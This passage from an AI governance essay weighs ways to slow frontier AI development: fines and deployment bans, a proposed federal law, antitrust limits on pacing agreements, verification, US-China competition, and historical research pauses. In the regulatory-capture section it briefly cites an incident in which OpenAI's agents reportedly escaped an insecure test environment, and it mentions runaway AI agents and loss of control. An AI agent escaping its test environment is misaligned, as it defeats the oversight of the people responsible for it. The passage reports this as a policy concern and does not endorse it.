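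The EU's fine is large enough to matter because it grows with the company, but it is based on the previous financial year's turnover, and Anthropic has been growing quickly. If last year's turnover was a tenth of the current rate, the expected fine would be about $100 million, and Anthropic would again save money by releasing early.

A company could also face damage to its reputation, lawsuits and fines for breaking several rules with one release, so the real cost would be higher than the table shows. Even so, fines like California's are too small to make a company give up a month of sales. They are suited to duties that cost little, such as filing a report, and keeping incident reports confidential helps by making honesty less embarrassing.

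If a regulator can block a model, the company earns nothing from it until the regulator is satisfied, and officials would almost certainly notice a public release. More than 80% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old. If a regulator could take all of these off the market for a month, Anthropic could lose up to $4.5 billion, so even a 10% chance of such an order would cost it more, on average, than waiting. An EU order would cost less because the EU can restrict sales only in Europe.

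Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, also expects that orders to stop using a system will hurt companies more than fines will, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

Blocking training or internal deployment is harder, because outsiders can't see when either begins. A regulator would need evaluators inside the company or reliable records of how staff use the models. Without them, officials would rarely get the chance to enforce a ban.

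### What Congress could add

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outsiders would test them for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release. His November essay goes further, with five principles for a federal law:

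- risk assessments, which a company would have to complete before it trained a new model or used it internally
- compulsory testing and audits by a government agency or outsiders it has licensed
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, including the waiting period of 60 to 90 days
- pacing, which would make further gains in capability depend on progress in safety

According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could also block training and internal deployment, subject to a defined legal process. This is an important change from June because it would also cover models a company never releases.

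Two bipartisan bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

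All three bills will expire if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the chances of a strong law. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes a possible veto as a defence against heavy-handed rules. Compulsory testing therefore seems more likely to pass than the Sanders and Casar ban, and sponsors could try to attach a testing requirement to a bill that Trump needs to sign.

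The Cato Institute is especially worried that a president could use safety as an excuse to shut down a company he dislikes. It wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. It also likes the clear threshold in a draft bill from Anthropic, which is the same as SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism.

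Even a clear threshold leaves room for mistakes and favouritism, because a regulator who wants to prevent a disaster has to predict deaths rather than count them afterward. Amodei himself warns that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. If they block a safe model, the public loses its benefits, and if they approve a dangerous one, the company can point to the approval, as Boeing could with the 737 MAX. Courts can more easily check whether officials followed the law than whether their forecast was right.

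Legislation is also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about 18 months later. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' cyber skills were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, they would double almost four times in those 18 months. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws acknowledged in September that AI was likely to move faster than government, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked companies to act in the meantime, but not as a replacement for laws.

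Legislators can save time by letting an agency update the details. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but it can't make them itself. New York's new office can write rules, which should be quicker than passing another law.

### Would federal law replace state laws?

A federal law could also weaken regulation by overriding state laws, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. David Sacks, the White House adviser, argues that a patchwork of state rules slows American companies in the race with China. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* replies that only 33 of the 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI.

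State laws differ even less on frontier safety. California and New York use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills are converging on published safety frameworks. A company could satisfy both states' deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting New York's.

In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject one attempt to override state AI laws. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), Congress has usually replaced state technology laws only when it had a federal rule to put in their place. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed. This would protect existing state laws, but companies would have less reason to support the bill, since many want a single national rule.

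### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues in more detail that audits and embedded evaluators require lawyers and compliance staff, which the largest developers already have. It also criticizes the proposals for doing little about the faults that let OpenAI's agents escape, such as an insecure test environment.

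The existing laws partly address the first objection by exempting small companies from the most expensive duties, and they don't cover businesses that only use AI. But a company with $600 million in revenue would have most of the same duties as Google. A fixed audit bill of $10 million would take 1.7% of that company's revenue, compared with about 0.015% of Anthropic's at its current rate.

The paperwork in Amodei's proposals would burden small developers most. A waiting period would most affect a company whose newest model greatly speeds up its research, which is likely to be one of the leaders. Limits that depend on dangerous capabilities would also reach the leaders first. The waiting period and the capability limits would slow Anthropic down, which makes the charge of regulatory capture less convincing, but they could still help Anthropic by slowing a rival that was about to overtake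 it.

Hot Air argues that outside auditing would give Anthropic power over its competitors, because many AI safety groups have financial or personal ties to the company, its founders and its investors. The evaluator METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence against this, but a government shouldn't have to rely on one evaluator's integrity.

People with the skills to evaluate AI developers are scarce, and they often move between the developers and the organizations that scrutinize them. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few qualified evaluators. A law could instead have the government assign evaluators, pay them from a fee on all large developers, and make them wait before joining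 a company they had examined.

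## Arranging for rival developers to slow down together

A developer that wants to slow down may still wait for its rivals. If it slows down first, it loses customers and researchers, and the field continues at the pace of its least careful developer. A national law would solve this for the companies it covers, but Congress hasn't passed one, and an American law would have little power over a developer in China.

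Rivals could instead agree to slow down together. The agreement would need a limit that applies to all of them, a way to check that each one keeps to it, a response to cheating, and legal permission.

### What the chief executives backed in September

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who could confirm that a developer was keeping its promises about pace. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

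Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes how an agreement between developers might work. For example, once a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed alignment checks before developing it further. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

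Amodei's rivals all supported him, but in slightly different ways. According to Business Standard, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his own idea that competitors should review each other's models before release. Hassabis pointed to his proposal for a standards body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. None of them seems to have named a speed, a date or an amount of computing power, so nobody could later tell whether a company had broken its word.

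Anthropic followed September's Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, as Tech Trenches points out, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. These releases are weak evidence of bad faith, because pacing allows progress and the companies had probably done much of the work before September. But they do show how little anyone had to do in the short run to follow the appeal.

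The White House accord of September 29 didn't set the missing limit. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the event without signing. The text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of a joint slowdown.

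### "We will if they will"

A company can protect itself by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. In June 2026, Tech Trenches described an early Anthropic pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

The arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose a company has five rivals and each is 80% likely to join, independently of the others. The chance that all five join is

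0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

If the company promised to slow down once any four of the five had joined, the chance would rise to 74%. The fifth company could then carry on at full speed, which the others might accept if it were far behind but not if it were in the lead.

Conditional promises can also fail when everyone is sincere. If two companies each wait for the other to slow down first, neither will slow down. A useful pledge must specify which rivals it depends on, what they must do, and who decides whether they have done it. OpenAI's pledge of November 30 doesn't meet this standard. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to promise the same, but it set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

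In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulating all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace AI development, because regulation also covers companies that won't cooperate.

### Would an agreement be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal without weighing them, including a bare promise between competitors to limit output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that a safety motive would then probably not be a defense.

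In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

Companies can take several steps without agreeing to slow down. They can share reports of attacks and model flaws, a practice federal agencies accepted for cybersecurity in 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes such exchanges as much safer under antitrust law than talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development. Each company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic has. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for a law that would slow them all down.

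Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Several measures could give the companies more certainty, and they protect different things.

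| Form of protection | Who grants it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Whatever conduct the law describes | Conduct outside that description |
| Partial safe harbour, as for registered joint research | Congress | Softer legal tests or lower damages | An agreement whose main purpose is to limit output |
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Conduct the agencies say they are unlikely to challenge | Lawsuits by customers and states |
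| Business-review letter | Justice Department | One plan that companies have described in advance | The same lawsuits, and a later change of mind |

Officials dislike the idea of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work but offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

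*AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts selected by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Smaller developers share this worry. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian company Cohere, objected to a few commercial allies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

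Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and one has already begun. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action, arguing that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI should slow down for safety but don't want the companies to arrange it privately. Their case may be hard to prove because the chief executives' public statements contain little that looks like a binding agreement. A precise and verifiable deal would do more for safety but would be easier to challenge in court.

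### How rivals could check each other

An agreement could use several kinds of evidence, because each has gaps.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a developer owns | Smuggled or rented chips, and methods that get more out of each chip |
| Inspecting data centres | Large undeclared sites and, with access to the computers' records, what the chips are doing | Small sites, and research disguised as work for customers |
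| Interviewing staff | What a project is for, and whether the written records are honest | Projects that the staff don't know about or won't discuss |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects that inspectors wouldn't know to ask about | Projects whose few members are loyal or afraid |

A small error in a chip count can hide a large project. If a developer with a million chips omits 2% of them from its declaration, it has 20,000 to use in secret. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the rate of a leading chip from 2022, they would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under five months. California's frontier law starts to apply at that size of training run. Newer chips would need less time.

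Whistleblowers become less useful as AI takes over research. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 500 people does so is about 99% (1 − 0.99^500). With 20 people directing thousands of AI agents, the chance falls to about 18%.

Amodei has suggested the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s, as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. The article suggests a better model is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were too hard to detect from a distance.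 By the same reasoning, a first AI agreement should limit things that outsiders can see, such as chips and large data centres, and add rules on internal use only where evaluators have access.

Detection also has to be fast. If an agreement halves everyone's speed and one company secretly works at full speed for four months, it gains two months of progress on the others, a valuable lead among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

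If one developer cheats, the simplest response is for the others to speed up again, but this ends the agreement. Jointly refusing to deal with the cheat could create a new antitrust problem. Embedded evaluators can expose a cheat but can't make cheating unprofitable. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that such monitoring has little effect unless the government can impose serious penalties.

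### China and the American lead

Opponents of a slowdown often say it would hand the lead to China. How much this matters depends partly on the size of the lead, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Suppose it is 6 to 12 months.

The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants would fit inside the assumed lead. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead by the time AI research is fully automated, and between 29% and 83% by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. A rule that seems manageable at first could therefore become a serious risk later.

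Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, but a one-year slowdown would use up even a 12-month US lead over China. Either China has to slow down as well or the lead has to grow. Amodei wants to pursue both, by talking to China while keeping export controls on chips. The New Indian Express sees a tension between these aims, because the United States would have to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time.

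These calculations may exaggerate how much the United States would lose by slowing down. Chinese developers learn from American research and sometimes train their models on the answers of American models, so an American slowdown would also slow China.

China's state-run *China Daily* objected to the plan, saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept limits from a country that is trying to widen its advantage.

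The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leading country pauses and the follower races to catch up. The follower loses its reason to race if it comes to see losing control of AI as harmful enough, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that is right, evidence about accidents could do more than export controls to produce an agreement.

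The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping made a small start. In matching statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold more talks in November. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't limit either country's models, and its value depends on whether each government admits to embarrassing failures.

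Neither Trump nor Xi promised to slow down. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

### Pacing, a pause, or neither

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. But he doesn't rule one out entirely. His September plan has four levels of possible cooperation with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. He mainly objects to stopping before China has agreed to do the same.

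Lifland and the AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work but go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

A lead of 6 to 12 months limits how long talks under this plan can last. If they took longer, the United States would have to resume development or risk falling behind, and China could gain by prolonging them. Washington and Moscow needed two and a half years to negotiate the first SALT agreements. The hotline is a starting point, but a treaty with inspections would require much more. Amodei's plan carries less of this risk, but it gives China a weaker signal and may leave safety researchers too little time.

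A third group sees little reason to slow down. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. A short slowdown is less risky than Trump suggests if a short lead isn't decisive, but if it is, each side has more to fear from an agreement that the other might break.

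The benefits of AI are a separate argument against delay, and Amodei feels it personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would cost about 6 million lives. With some 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than

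6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

This leaves out future generations and every benefit except longer life. Still, it suggests that lost benefits are a weak objection to a slowdown if it makes AI noticeably safer, but a strong one otherwise. It is harder to tell whether a given slowdown would lower the risk or just change who builds the technology first.

### Asilomar and the gain-of-function pause

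Scientists have stopped dangerous research before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The halt lasted about seven months, until about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume under precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't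 survive outside. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the laboratories it funded.

No breach of the original halt seems to have come to light. The halt was short and narrow, the field was small, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, didn't co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Compliance was less complete once researchers were competing for something valuable. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to be first to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

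The second precedent comes from gain-of-function research, which in its most disputed form makes viruses more dangerous to study how a pandemic might start. In January 2012 leading flu researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work for 60 days, then extended the halt to about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing public or private funding to pause voluntarily.

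The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review. It initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. Laboratories that depended on federal grants had little choice but to comply, while private and foreign ones were free to continue. The definition of the research covered also left gaps. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a bat coronavirus project it funded, which included experiments in Wuhan. Trump ordered a new funding pause in May 2025.

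Virologists risked grants and publications, and the biologists of 1974 risked being second to a discovery, whereas AI developers risk billions of dollars in sales. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. Commercial restraint is possible, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back a model at some cost, but those delays lasted weeks or a few months.

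The 2014 pause also worked because one government paid for much of the research. No single funder has that power over frontier AI. The nearest equivalent is control over the supply of advanced chips. Very few manufacturers make them, so governments could enforce a slowdown partly by controlling new deliveries, though developers would keep the chips they already own.
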